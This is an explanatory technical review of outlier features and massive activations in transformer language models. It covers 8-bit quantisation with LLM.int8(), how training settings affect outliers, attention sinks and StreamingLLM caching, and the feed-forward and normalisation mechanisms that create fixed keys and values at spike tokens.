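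The next table gives perplexity on C4 for the five Fairseq models. The zero-point method in the fourth row shifts the data so that the quantisation grid runs from the smallest value to the largest. This helps when outliers lie only on one side of zero, because absolute-maximum quantisation then leaves almost half the grid unused.

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
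| Full precision (32-bit) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absolute maximum, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Absolute maximum, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Zero-point, one scale per matrix | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With plain 8-bit quantisation, the 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 19.08, worse than the model a tenth of its size. Vector-wise scales reversed less than half of this degradation, and decomposition reversed all of it. On OPT-175B, vector-wise quantisation without decomposition reduced accuracy on four standard tasks to chance, while LLM.int8() matched the 16-bit model.

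The first column of the table fits less well with the idea that the damage grows with scale. Plain 8-bit conversion more than triples the perplexity of the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, and raises that of the 13-billion model by 53 per cent. The smallest model already has outliers with a median of −23, larger in magnitude than those of the 2.7-billion model. Within this family, the damage is severe in the smallest model, mild at intermediate sizes and severe again in the largest.

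The method mainly saves memory. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM needs 1.96 times less memory and runs on three large graphics processors instead of eight, at nearly the same speed (247 milliseconds per token instead of 239). The extra steps slow down smaller models. For the first feed-forward matrix, Dettmers and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.81 times at the size used in a 175-billion-parameter model, but a slowdown at the sizes used in models with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer.

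### Sudden against size, smooth against perplexity

The share of layers affected by outliers rises sharply between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, but Dettmers and colleagues found that it rises smoothly and exponentially as perplexity falls. They concluded that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, which is affected by several factors, including model size and the amount and quality of training data.

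The number of outlier features never falls as perplexity decreases from model to model, but it both rises and falls as model size increases. For example, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters has two outlier features and a perplexity of 21.0, while the slightly smaller Fairseq model, with 1.3 billion parameters, has four outlier features and a perplexity of 15.9.

The jump looks sudden partly because of the choice of models. The models on either side of it are GPT-J and a Fairseq model, which differ in training data, software and some details of architecture. The next smaller Fairseq model has 2.7 billion parameters, and outlier features affect 52 per cent of its layers. Within the Fairseq family, the rise to 100 per cent could have happened anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

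The smooth curve also calls for some caution, because it is a line fitted through ten points. In the data, the share of affected layers dips just before it jumps from 62 to 100 per cent as perplexity falls from 13.8 to 13.3. Perplexity on C4 is an imperfect measure of quality, because it also depends on how closely a model's training data resemble C4. The Fairseq models were trained partly on text from Common Crawl, the web archive from which C4 comes.

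In his blog post, Dettmers nevertheless described transformers above and below 6.7 billion parameters as two different types, and warned researchers not to generalise from one to the other.

### Training choices or scale?

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) challenged this in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*. They noted that OPT-175B loses much of its accuracy when quantised to 8 bits, while BLOOM, which is almost the same size, loses little. Size alone can't explain the difference, but the two models differ in many other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the cause. So they trained their own models from scratch with one architecture and changed only the training settings.

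Most of the comparisons used models with 6 billion parameters, trained for up to 75,000 steps. Each model was quantised vector-wise, without decomposition, and the relative change in its average score on eight language tasks was measured.

- **Weight decay**, which pulls weights towards zero during training. With a setting of 0.1, the model lost 0.09 per cent. With 0.001, it lost 1.36 per cent.
- **Gradient clipping**, which caps the size of the gradient behind each update. Adding it to the model with the weak weight decay turned the loss of 1.36 per cent into a gain of 0.41.
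- **Dropout**, which switches off random parts of the network during training. More dropout meant more damage, up to 0.57 per cent.
- **Number format.** Of the two common 16-bit formats, bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes than fp16. A model trained in fp16 with a weight decay of 0.01 lost 1.73 per cent, the worst result of all. Its bf16 counterpart lost nothing. BLOOM trained in bf16 and OPT in fp16.

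Ahmadian and colleagues then used the best settings to train models of 410 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters in full. The largest scored 77.31 before conversion and 77.39 after. It lost 0.01 per cent on three of the tasks, whereas OPT-66B loses about 42 per cent. None of the four models had any outlier features by the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues.

This disproves the idea that a transformer must develop outlier features once it is large enough. The experiments are much weaker evidence about what causes outlier features. With the worst settings, rounding lowered the score by 1.73 per cent, far less than the drop in OPT's score, and some models scored higher after rounding than before, so part of the variation must be noise. More importantly, even the models with the worst settings had no outlier features by the original criterion. Something that all these runs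 shared, and that OPT and the Fairseq models lacked, must have kept the values small. It might be the architecture or the data, neither of which the researchers varied. They noticed that every LayerNorm scaling factor in the OPT model they examined was exactly 1, but they didn't test whether this matters.

They also could not find a count of outliers that predicted the damage. When they lowered the cut-off to 4.2, so that their smallest model had one outlier feature, most of the others still had none. When they set the cut-off at four standard deviations above the mean, the 410-million-parameter model had 55 outlier features and the 6-billion-parameter model had seven. The models that lost 0.09 and 1.36 per cent had two each.

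Later studies support the broader claim that training matters. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, confirmed that stronger weight decay makes models easier to quantise, though the learning rate had a larger effect. They rounded only the weights, to 3 or 4 bits, so their result is weak evidence about outliers in hidden states. *μnit Scaling* (2025) is more directly relevant. It found outliers in the block inputs of standard models at every size from 1 to 13 billion parameters, but none in the block inputs of models trained with its own scaling scheme.

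Besides BERT-base and the smallest Fairseq model, other models below the supposed threshold of 6.7 billion parameters also have outlier dimensions or degrade in 8 bits. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found outlier dimensions early in the training of a 1-billion-parameter model. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained a standard 125-million-parameter model whose perplexity rose from 16.00 to an average of 63.4 when quantised to 8 bits, although the result varied widely with the data used to set the quantisation scales.

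The threshold of 6.7 billion parameters is specific to the models that Dettmers and colleagues tested and may not apply to other transformers. Their explanation of the quality loss is better supported, since taking a few dimensions out of the 8-bit multiplication restores the lost quality at every size they tried. The problem may still get worse with scale when the training method is fixed, as the Fairseq models go from two outlier features to seven as they grow.

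The link between outlier features and perplexity is probably not causal either. He et al. trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one standard and one with a redesigned block. The standard model's kurtosis passed 600 and the other's stayed below 10, yet they reached the same loss. Predicting whether a model will still work after 8-bit conversion therefore requires looking at its activations. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) records the largest activation in each of 27 models from eight families and relates it to the error from 8-bit rounding.

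## Llama 2 7B: four activations the model cannot lose

In Llama 2 7B, the largest hidden-state values occur at only one or two tokens of a text, whereas outlier features are large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues named these values massive activations in 2024. For a short sentence, each layer produces about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive. Setting these four to zero in a single layer ruins the model's performance, but replacing them with their averages makes no measurable difference.

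### Where the values occur

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and all its massive activations are in dimensions 1415 and 2533. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. A text without a full stop or newline has only two, both at the first token. In one example, the four massive activations had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The next largest magnitude was 157, and the median was 0.2.

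The values appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. A feed-forward block adds them in one step. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single dimension of that block's input determines whether a token receives them.

Other language models also have massive activations in a few fixed dimensions, but the tokens differ. Sun and colleagues found three patterns:

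| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first full stop or newline | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
| First token, delimiters, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that massive activations appear at the first token because every later token can attend to it, the same reason Xiao and colleagues gave for attention sinks. Delimiters carry little meaning, so overwriting part of their hidden state loses little. A model may also need a layer or two to pass a token's meaning to other tokens before it can reuse the token. These explanations are plausible, but Sun and colleagues did not test them.

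The locations of the massive activations can also depend on whether the input starts with the special beginning-of-text token that many models expect. Sun and colleagues left it out by default. Adding it changes nothing in Llama 2 7B and 13B, but in Mixtral some of the massive activations move to it. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Mistral-7B an ordinary first token sometimes has no massive activations. When the special token comes first, it has them and the first delimiter no longer does.

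*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found further exceptions. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, massive activations also occur at words with a clear meaning, such as "polished" and "cold". In several Gemma models the values keep growing from layer to layer instead of levelling off. Gemma 3's values exceed the maximum of the fp16 number format, about 65,500.

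### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run normally. They measured perplexity on three text datasets, two of which are shown here, and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Massive activations | 7B: WikiText | 7B: C4 | 7B: accuracy | 13B: WikiText | 13B: C4 | 13B: accuracy |
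|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 5,526 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40 per cent, because three of the tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. Zeroing the massive activations therefore removed all of the model's measurable ability on these tests. Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did not hurt its performance.

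The infinite perplexity is probably due to a numerical error, such as a probability rounded to zero. When Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, they got a perplexity of 8,115 on WikiText. The model is still close to useless at that level, since guessing evenly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000.

The means came from 100 texts in a different collection, RedPajama, so they contain no information about the test texts. The model therefore needs the values to be large, but they don't have to vary from text to text.

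The four activations vary somewhat between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest value in the 7B model averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0. That standard deviation is only 5.5 per cent of the mean, but it is about 700 times the size of a median activation. Low relative variation alone therefore does not show that the values carry no information, and the replacement experiment is much stronger evidence for that claim.

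Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to a bias, the constant $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$. Suppose a spike token has the hidden state $h = c + r$, where $c$ contains only the massive values and $r$ contains everything else. A matrix $W$ that reads this state gives

$$Wh = Wc + Wr$$

If $c$ is the same for every text, $Wc$ is a fixed vector and acts like $b$. Normalisation strengthens the effect. Two of the 4,096 dimensions have average values of 2,557 and −1,507, so the root mean square is at least 46, and RMSNorm shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to about 0.004. The next block's input at a spike token is therefore almost entirely constant.

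Like the removal of dimensions 308 and 381 from BERT, the experiment measures how much a trained model depends on these activations. It does not show what the constant is for, although other evidence links it to attention sinks. It also does not show that a transformer needs massive activations to predict text well. Sun and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 with explicit biases in its attention blocks, and it reached the same loss without developing any massive activations.

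As in BERT, zeroing the activations also makes the other values larger after the next normalisation, so the damage could come from this increase as well as from the missing constant.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from models in which only some layers use ordinary attention, while the others use a form that compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size. Massive activations peak just before each ordinary attention layer, including in public models with up to 397 billion parameters. In six smaller models, zeroing the first token's four largest values before each of these layers lowered average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6 to 29.4 per cent. Keeping the normalisation's divisor at its original value still left substantial losses, so the enlargement of the remaining values can't explain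 all of the damage.

Replacing the values with a mean also hurt these models, unlike in the Llama 2 experiment, but the two experiments used different means. Sun and colleagues averaged the massive activations themselves over many texts. Su and colleagues averaged each dimension over all tokens of the same prompt. Most tokens have ordinary values in that dimension, so this mean is far below the massive value, and using it is closer to removing the massive value.

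### Overlap with outlier features

Sun and colleagues found that none of the outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 13B were dimensions with massive activations, so in these models massive activations are not simply the largest values of outlier features. They used the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues and counted a dimension if it met the criterion in more than 90 of 100 texts. This gave 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model.

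These dimensions have massive values at only one or two tokens in a long text, which is too few to make them outlier features, and they evidently don't exceed the cut-off of 6 at enough other tokens to qualify. Llama 2 therefore has two separate sets of unusual dimensions, one with moderately large values at many tokens and one with massive values at very few.

Massive activations overlap with outliers in the normalisation parameters. In the 13B model, massive activations occur in dimensions 2100 and 4743. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already identified these two dimensions in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, because altering them throughout the network did far more harm than altering any other they tried. They then changed a single RMSNorm factor, the one for dimension 2100 before the second layer's attention block.

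| Change to one factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 5.865 |
| Dimension 2100, second layer: set to 1 | 83,224 |
| Dimension 2100, second layer: multiplied by 10 | 4,363 |
| Dimension 2100, first layer: set to 1 | 5.866 |
| Dimension 2800, second layer: set to 1 | 5.860 |

Changing one parameter out of 13 billion can ruin the model. Setting the factor to 1 did more harm than multiplying it by 10, which suggests that its learned value is well below 0.1. The massive activations in this model first appear in layer 4, two layers after this factor, so the factor may affect whether or where they form rather than damp existing ones.

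How much overlap researchers find between outlier dimensions and massive activations depends on how they define an outlier. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) names 1512 and 2533 as the outlier dimensions of the 7B model, and 2100 and 4743 as those of the 13B model. Three of these four contain massive activations. Researchers tend to find massive activations when they search for dimensions whose alteration harms the model, but miss them when they search for dimensions that are large at many tokens.

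A model can also depend on a large constant stored at every position instead of only at a spike token. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), its dimension 3848 has a very large value at every position, up to five times the next largest outlier, and removing it makes the model repeat itself in loops.

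### Models that lose little

Sun and colleagues ran their removal experiment on only two language models, both from the Llama 2 family. Owen and colleagues repeated it on 18 models, this time with the beginning-of-text token in place. The table gives WikiText perplexity for 14 of them.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
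| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | about 10²⁴ |

Another model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. In the other 17, setting these activations to their mean left WikiText perplexity almost unchanged. The finding that massive activations are constants therefore holds widely, unlike the finding that a model can't work without them.

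Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break when their massive activations were removed. Removal is mostly harmless in models with the older type of feed-forward block, which computes one widened vector instead of two, but Falcon-7B is an exception. Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B are almost unaffected even though they have the newer type. Size does not explain the difference, since Gemma 3 breaks at 4 billion parameters but not at 1 or 12 billion. The most damaged models tend to be those whose massive activations rise abruptly, stay level across layers and then fall abruptly, as in Llama 2 7B, but Gemma-7B does not fit this pattern.

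Part of this pattern may come from the intervention. Owen and colleagues zeroed the values only once, where they first appeared. In Llama 2 7B, this removes them permanently because a single layer creates them. In OPT and Phi-2, the values accumulate over many layers, so later layers can partly rebuild them. Zeroing the same positions in every layer would show whether these two models perform as well without the values.

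The Gemma models also show that a spike token can matter for reasons beyond its massive activations. Without the beginning-of-text token, Gemma-2-9B has no massive activations, and its perplexity rises from 6.38 to 122.60. Keeping the token but zeroing its massive activations raises perplexity only to 7.09. Most of the increase from omitting the token must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the model was never trained on texts without it.

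Experiments on single weights also give mixed results. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing a few weights that earlier work had identified as indispensable ruined OLMo models. Zeroing the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and the chat version of Gemma-2-9B did no harm. This may mean that these models have no indispensable weights, or that size is a poor guide to finding them.

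### Less varied hidden states

Massive activations also affect measurements of a whole layer. The hidden states in the middle layers of language models seem to lie along very few directions, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that a single token with a huge hidden state is enough to produce this pattern.

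They put the hidden states of all tokens in a text into a matrix $X$, one row per token. The singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ of this matrix measure how much of the data lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The share of direction $j$ and the entropy of the shares are

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

If one direction accounts for everything, the entropy is zero. If all directions have equal shares, it is as high as possible.

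Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The direction of the first token alone accounts for at least $M$ of the total $M + R$, and the largest singular value belongs to the direction that accounts for most. Therefore

$$p_1 \geq \frac{M}{M+R}$$

The full theorem gives a slightly higher bound, by adding the part of the other hidden states that lies along the same direction.

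The average massive activations of Llama 2 7B give an $M$ of about 8.8 million. If a text has 99 other tokens whose values have a root mean square of 0.4, each has a squared length of about 655. $R$ is then about 65,000 and $p_1$ is at least 0.993, so the whole layer looks almost one-dimensional. With 4,095 other tokens, the bound falls to 0.77, so the effect of one spike token weakens as the text gets longer.

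Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the layers of six models on school mathematics problems. Entropy fell in the layers where the first token's hidden state grew, with an average correlation of −0.9 between the two changes. They stopped the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B from adding its output to the first token. The massive activations did not form, entropy stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sink disappeared. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, which create massive activations in more than one stage, blocking one stage only partly reduced the compression. This supports the suspicion that a single removal is too weak a test in some of the models Owen and colleagues studied. In some models, the sinks remained after the compression had gone.

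Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that language models work in three phases. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it while attention sinks limit further mixing, and the last layers refine the prediction as the norms of the tokens' hidden states become similar again. As evidence, they found that classifiers do best when trained on hidden states from the middle layers, while next-token prediction keeps improving through the last layer.

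The theorem describes a matrix that includes the spike token, and one enormous row makes a matrix look one-dimensional however varied the other rows are. It therefore does not establish that the middle layers compress information, since the hidden states of the remaining tokens could be as diverse as before. Measuring the entropy without the spike token would show whether they are. The loss of variety is more direct at the spike token, whose hidden state keeps nearly the same direction once the massive activations have formed, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026).

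### Vision transformers and registers

Some vision transformers also have massive activations. Sun and colleagues found fewer than four per image in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, in fixed dimensions but at patches that vary between images. The large version of MAE has none, although its dimension 927 is large at every patch. In CLIP, zeroing the two largest values clearly lowered accuracy at recognising objects, while setting them to their mean hardly changed it. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) had proposed adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input, and found that the unusually large hidden states then moved from the patches to the registers. It attributed this to the registers collecting information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing every register's hidden state, in every layer, with its average over 10,000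 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four sizes of DINOv2, so the registers act as constants for this task, though they might carry information that other tasks need. Retraining may not be necessary, since *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large hidden states to specific neurons and removed them from the patches by editing those neurons' activations in a trained model.

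## Llama 2 and Qwen: how massive activations produce attention sinks

Llama 2's massive activations act as constants, and most of what researchers know about their purpose concerns attention. The tokens that carry them are usually also attention sinks. In pre-norm models such as Llama and Qwen, a few weights in an early feed-forward block produce the massive activations, which then shape the attention pattern of most later layers. Researchers broadly agree on this explanation, but not on every step.

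### When the first tokens leave the cache

Xiao and colleagues found attention sinks while trying to run language models on texts of unlimited length. When generating text, a model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with every token. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits the cache's size, but predictions collapse as soon as the first token of the text drops out. The table shows results for Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

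| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The four newlines carry no information about the book, so the model had failed because it needed some token at the start of the sequence, not because it lacked information. Almost any token would work in that position.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax, which makes attention weights add up to one. If a head gives the first token 95 per cent of its attention and splits the other 5 per cent among recent tokens, removing the first token makes each recent token's weight 20 times larger. A head that had contributed almost nothing then adds a large and mostly irrelevant vector to the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations first appear in the output of the second layer, and heads attend heavily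 to the first token in every layer after that.

Leaving the initial tokens out of the cache harms some models more than others. With a cache of 2,048 recent tokens, MPT-7B had a perplexity of 460, which fell to 15 when the cache also held the first token. Falcon-7B's perplexity fell only from 17.9 to 12.1, perhaps because it also has massive activations at ordinary words, some of which stay among the recent tokens. Llama 2 7B needed more than one initial token. With a cache of 4,096, its perplexity was 3,360 with no initial token, 11.9 with one and 9.6 with four. Xiao and colleagues attribute the need for several tokens to the model's training texts, which usually began with an arbitrary token because the developers cut them into chunks after adding the start markers.

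StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones in the cache, and numbers them by their position in the cache instead of in the text. With this method, models from four families stayed stable over 4 million tokens, though a model cannot use anything that has left the cache. Recomputing the whole window for every new token also works, but it is up to 22 times slower.

### From an early spike to a late cancellation

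Sun and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models by recording what each block adds to the residual stream. One or two early feed-forward blocks add the extreme values. The middle blocks add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same dimensions, so the values stay nearly constant. Near the output, one or more blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign, which brings the hidden state back to its normal range.

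| Model | Layers | Blocks that add the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Feed-forward, layer 2 | Feed-forward, layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Feed-forward, layer 4 | Feed-forward, layer 39; attention, layer 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Feed-forward, layers 4 and 5 | Feed-forward, layer 27; attention, layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Feed-forward, layer 5 | Feed-forward, layers 45 to 47; attention, layer 48 |
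| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Feed-forward, layer 7 | Feed-forward, layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Feed-forward, layer 7 | Attention, layer 40 |

*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* had identified the same two layers in Llama 2 7B by a different method. It approximates each layer by a matrix, so that a hidden state $x$ becomes $x + Rx$. If the layer removes a spike, then $x + Rx \approx 0$, so $Rx \approx -x$. The spike must then lie along an eigenvector of $R$ (a direction that $R$ only stretches or flips) with a negative eigenvalue. Layer 31 has such an eigenvector. Such a layer shrinks whatever arrives along that direction, so it does not create a spike when none arrives.

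### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

A single block can turn ordinary inputs into values in the thousands because the feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen multiply two functions of the same input. For a normalised hidden state $h$, the block computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$. Sun and colleagues observed that in Llama 2 7B it changes the gate vector of a spike token very little, so they replaced $\text{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $w_{ki}$ the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ in row $k$ and column $i$. The output in dimension $k$ is then

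$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h) = h^\top S_k h$$

where $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Any such expression is a sum of squared projections of $h$ onto perpendicular directions, each multiplied by an eigenvalue of $S_k$. In most dimensions no eigenvalue stands out. In the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than the rest. If $s$ is its direction, a vector of length 1, then

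$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

RMSNorm gives $h$ the length $\sqrt{d}$, so $s\cdot h = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. This gives

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

(The paper's last line has $\sqrt{d}$ and an unsquared cosine, which does not follow from the line before it.)

In Llama 2 7B, $d$ is 4,096. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, and a token with that cosine to $s$ gives a $y_k$ of about $\lambda_k$. A token with a cosine of 0.5 gives $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$. The block therefore responds weakly to almost every token and very strongly to the few that point towards $s$.

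The same formula explains the fixed pattern of the massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that all the affected dimensions in a model share nearly the same direction $s$, so they spike together, in a ratio set by their eigenvalues. The sign of each spike is also fixed, because a square is never negative. This fits measurements of Llama 2 7B by Sun and colleagues (2024), in which the two largest values both have a standard deviation of 5.5 per cent of their mean, as they would if each were a constant multiplied by the same varying number.

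The large eigenvalue comes from a few columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ that have an unusually large entry in row $k$ and whose matching rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in almost the same direction. If both rows lie along $s$, the product $(g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h)$ is a multiple of $(s\cdot h)^2$, and the large entry magnifies it. Only the blocks that create or cancel the spike have such columns.

### Why the first token and delimiters set it off

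Sun and colleagues (2026) placed each vocabulary token in first position and checked whether it produced massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens did, as did 98.4 to 99.9 per cent of the vocabulary in six other Llama and Qwen models. The exceptions are mostly characters from rarely used scripts, whose embeddings barely changed during training.

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and each head multiplies the token's normalised state by a fixed matrix. Sun and colleagues argue that this fixed operation turns the state towards $s$. For later tokens, the attention block mixes in other tokens, so the result depends on the text.

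This explains why the rest of the text doesn't affect the first token. It explains less well why thousands of different words end up pointing in nearly the same direction. A fixed matrix generally maps different inputs to different outputs, so training must have shaped this one to map them close together. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* tested how general the effect is by putting random vectors, absent from the model's training, in first position. After layer 2, these vectors were longer than the hidden state of an ordinary later token, though sometimes shorter than those of real tokens in first position.

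This mechanism also explains two of the caching results. Four newlines can replace the first words of a book because a newline at the start of a text develops a massive activation, as any other token would there. Recomputing the window works because it puts a new token first each time, and that token then develops a massive activation.

Researchers disagree about the delimiters. According to Sun and colleagues (2026), the embeddings of full stops and newlines nearly line up with the learned factors of the early RMSNorms, so these embeddings are unusually large after normalisation. Many heads then make a delimiter attend mostly to itself, whatever came before. This makes it nearly equivalent to a first token, which can attend only to itself, and the same fixed matrices turn it towards $s$.

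*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* concludes instead that attention is almost irrelevant for delimiters. With all attention blocks removed from Llama 2 7B and each vocabulary token run through the model alone, four of the five longest hidden states after layer 2 belonged to the full stop, the Chinese full stop, the newline and the beginning-of-text token. This is strong evidence that a delimiter's hidden state can grow very long without attention. But in Llama 2 7B, only the first full stop or newline of a text has massive activations. Without attention, every full stop would have the same hidden state, so attention must at least prevent the later ones from developing massive activations, though neither paper explains how.

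### Normalisation makes spike tokens alike

The next attention block takes a normalised copy of the stream as input. In Llama 2 7B, normalisation reduces the average massive activations from 2,557 and −1,507 to 55.1 and −32.5. It also shrinks ordinary values to almost nothing, so nearly all of the block's input lies in two dimensions.

This also removes most of the difference between spike tokens. In the Llama 2 7B example from Sun and colleagues (2024), suppose the two largest of the four massive activations belong to the first token and the other two to the delimiter.

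| | First token | After RMSNorm | Delimiter | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger massive activation | 2,622 | 55.1 | 802 | 55.0 |
| Smaller massive activation | 1,547 | 32.5 | 477 | 32.7 |
| Ordinary value | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.014 |

The first token's spike is more than three times as large, but the two tokens are almost identical as inputs to attention. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine similarity between spike tokens in this model varied before the block that creates the spike and was close to 1 after it. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* reports an average angle of 3.1 degrees between high-norm hidden states across different texts, layers and positions.

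### A fixed key and a fixed value

A head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalised state by its key matrix. For a spike token, only two dimensions matter, so the key is approximately

$$k \approx 55.1\,r_a - 32.5\,r_b$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rows of the key matrix for those two dimensions. The rows are weights, so the key is nearly the same in every text. Each head has its own key matrix and so its own fixed key. If the queries of a head usually point towards this key, the spike token gets a high score from almost every later token and becomes a sink. If they point more towards the keys of ordinary tokens, the head distributes its attention according to the text.

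Sun and colleagues (2024) found the expected gap in Llama 2 7B when they averaged the pre-softmax scores over all heads in a layer. From layer 3 on, most pairs of ordinary tokens had negative scores, while scores for the two spike tokens were slightly positive. A slightly positive score is enough to make a token a sink because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Both the first token and the delimiter are sinks, which extends the finding of Xiao and colleagues.

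Sun and colleagues (2026) support the geometric explanation with a two-dimensional map of the queries and keys in one sink head and one other head. In the sink head, the queries lie closer to the spike tokens' keys than to other tokens' keys. Such maps distort distances, and two heads are a small sample, so the map illustrates the explanation more than it tests it. The derivation also omits Llama's method for encoding position, which rotates queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens.

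The value vector of a spike token is nearly fixed for the same reason as its key. Let $a$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to a single spike token, $v_s$ the spike token's value vector, and $\bar{v}_i$ the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The head's output is

$$o_i = a\,v_s + (1-a)\,\bar{v}_i$$

The term $a\,v_s$ always points in the same direction, and Sun and colleagues (2024) describe it as an implicit bias in the output of attention. Unlike an ordinary bias, it varies in size with the query. A large $a$ also shrinks the contribution of the other tokens. At $a = 0.9$, they contribute a tenth of what they would without the sink. The sink can therefore reduce the head's output to almost zero if $v_s$ is small.

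Sun and colleagues (2026) found that, apart from the sink, the heads with sinks attend mainly to nearby tokens. They suggest that these heads handle local sentence structure, and that the sink absorbs attention that would otherwise go to distant, irrelevant tokens.

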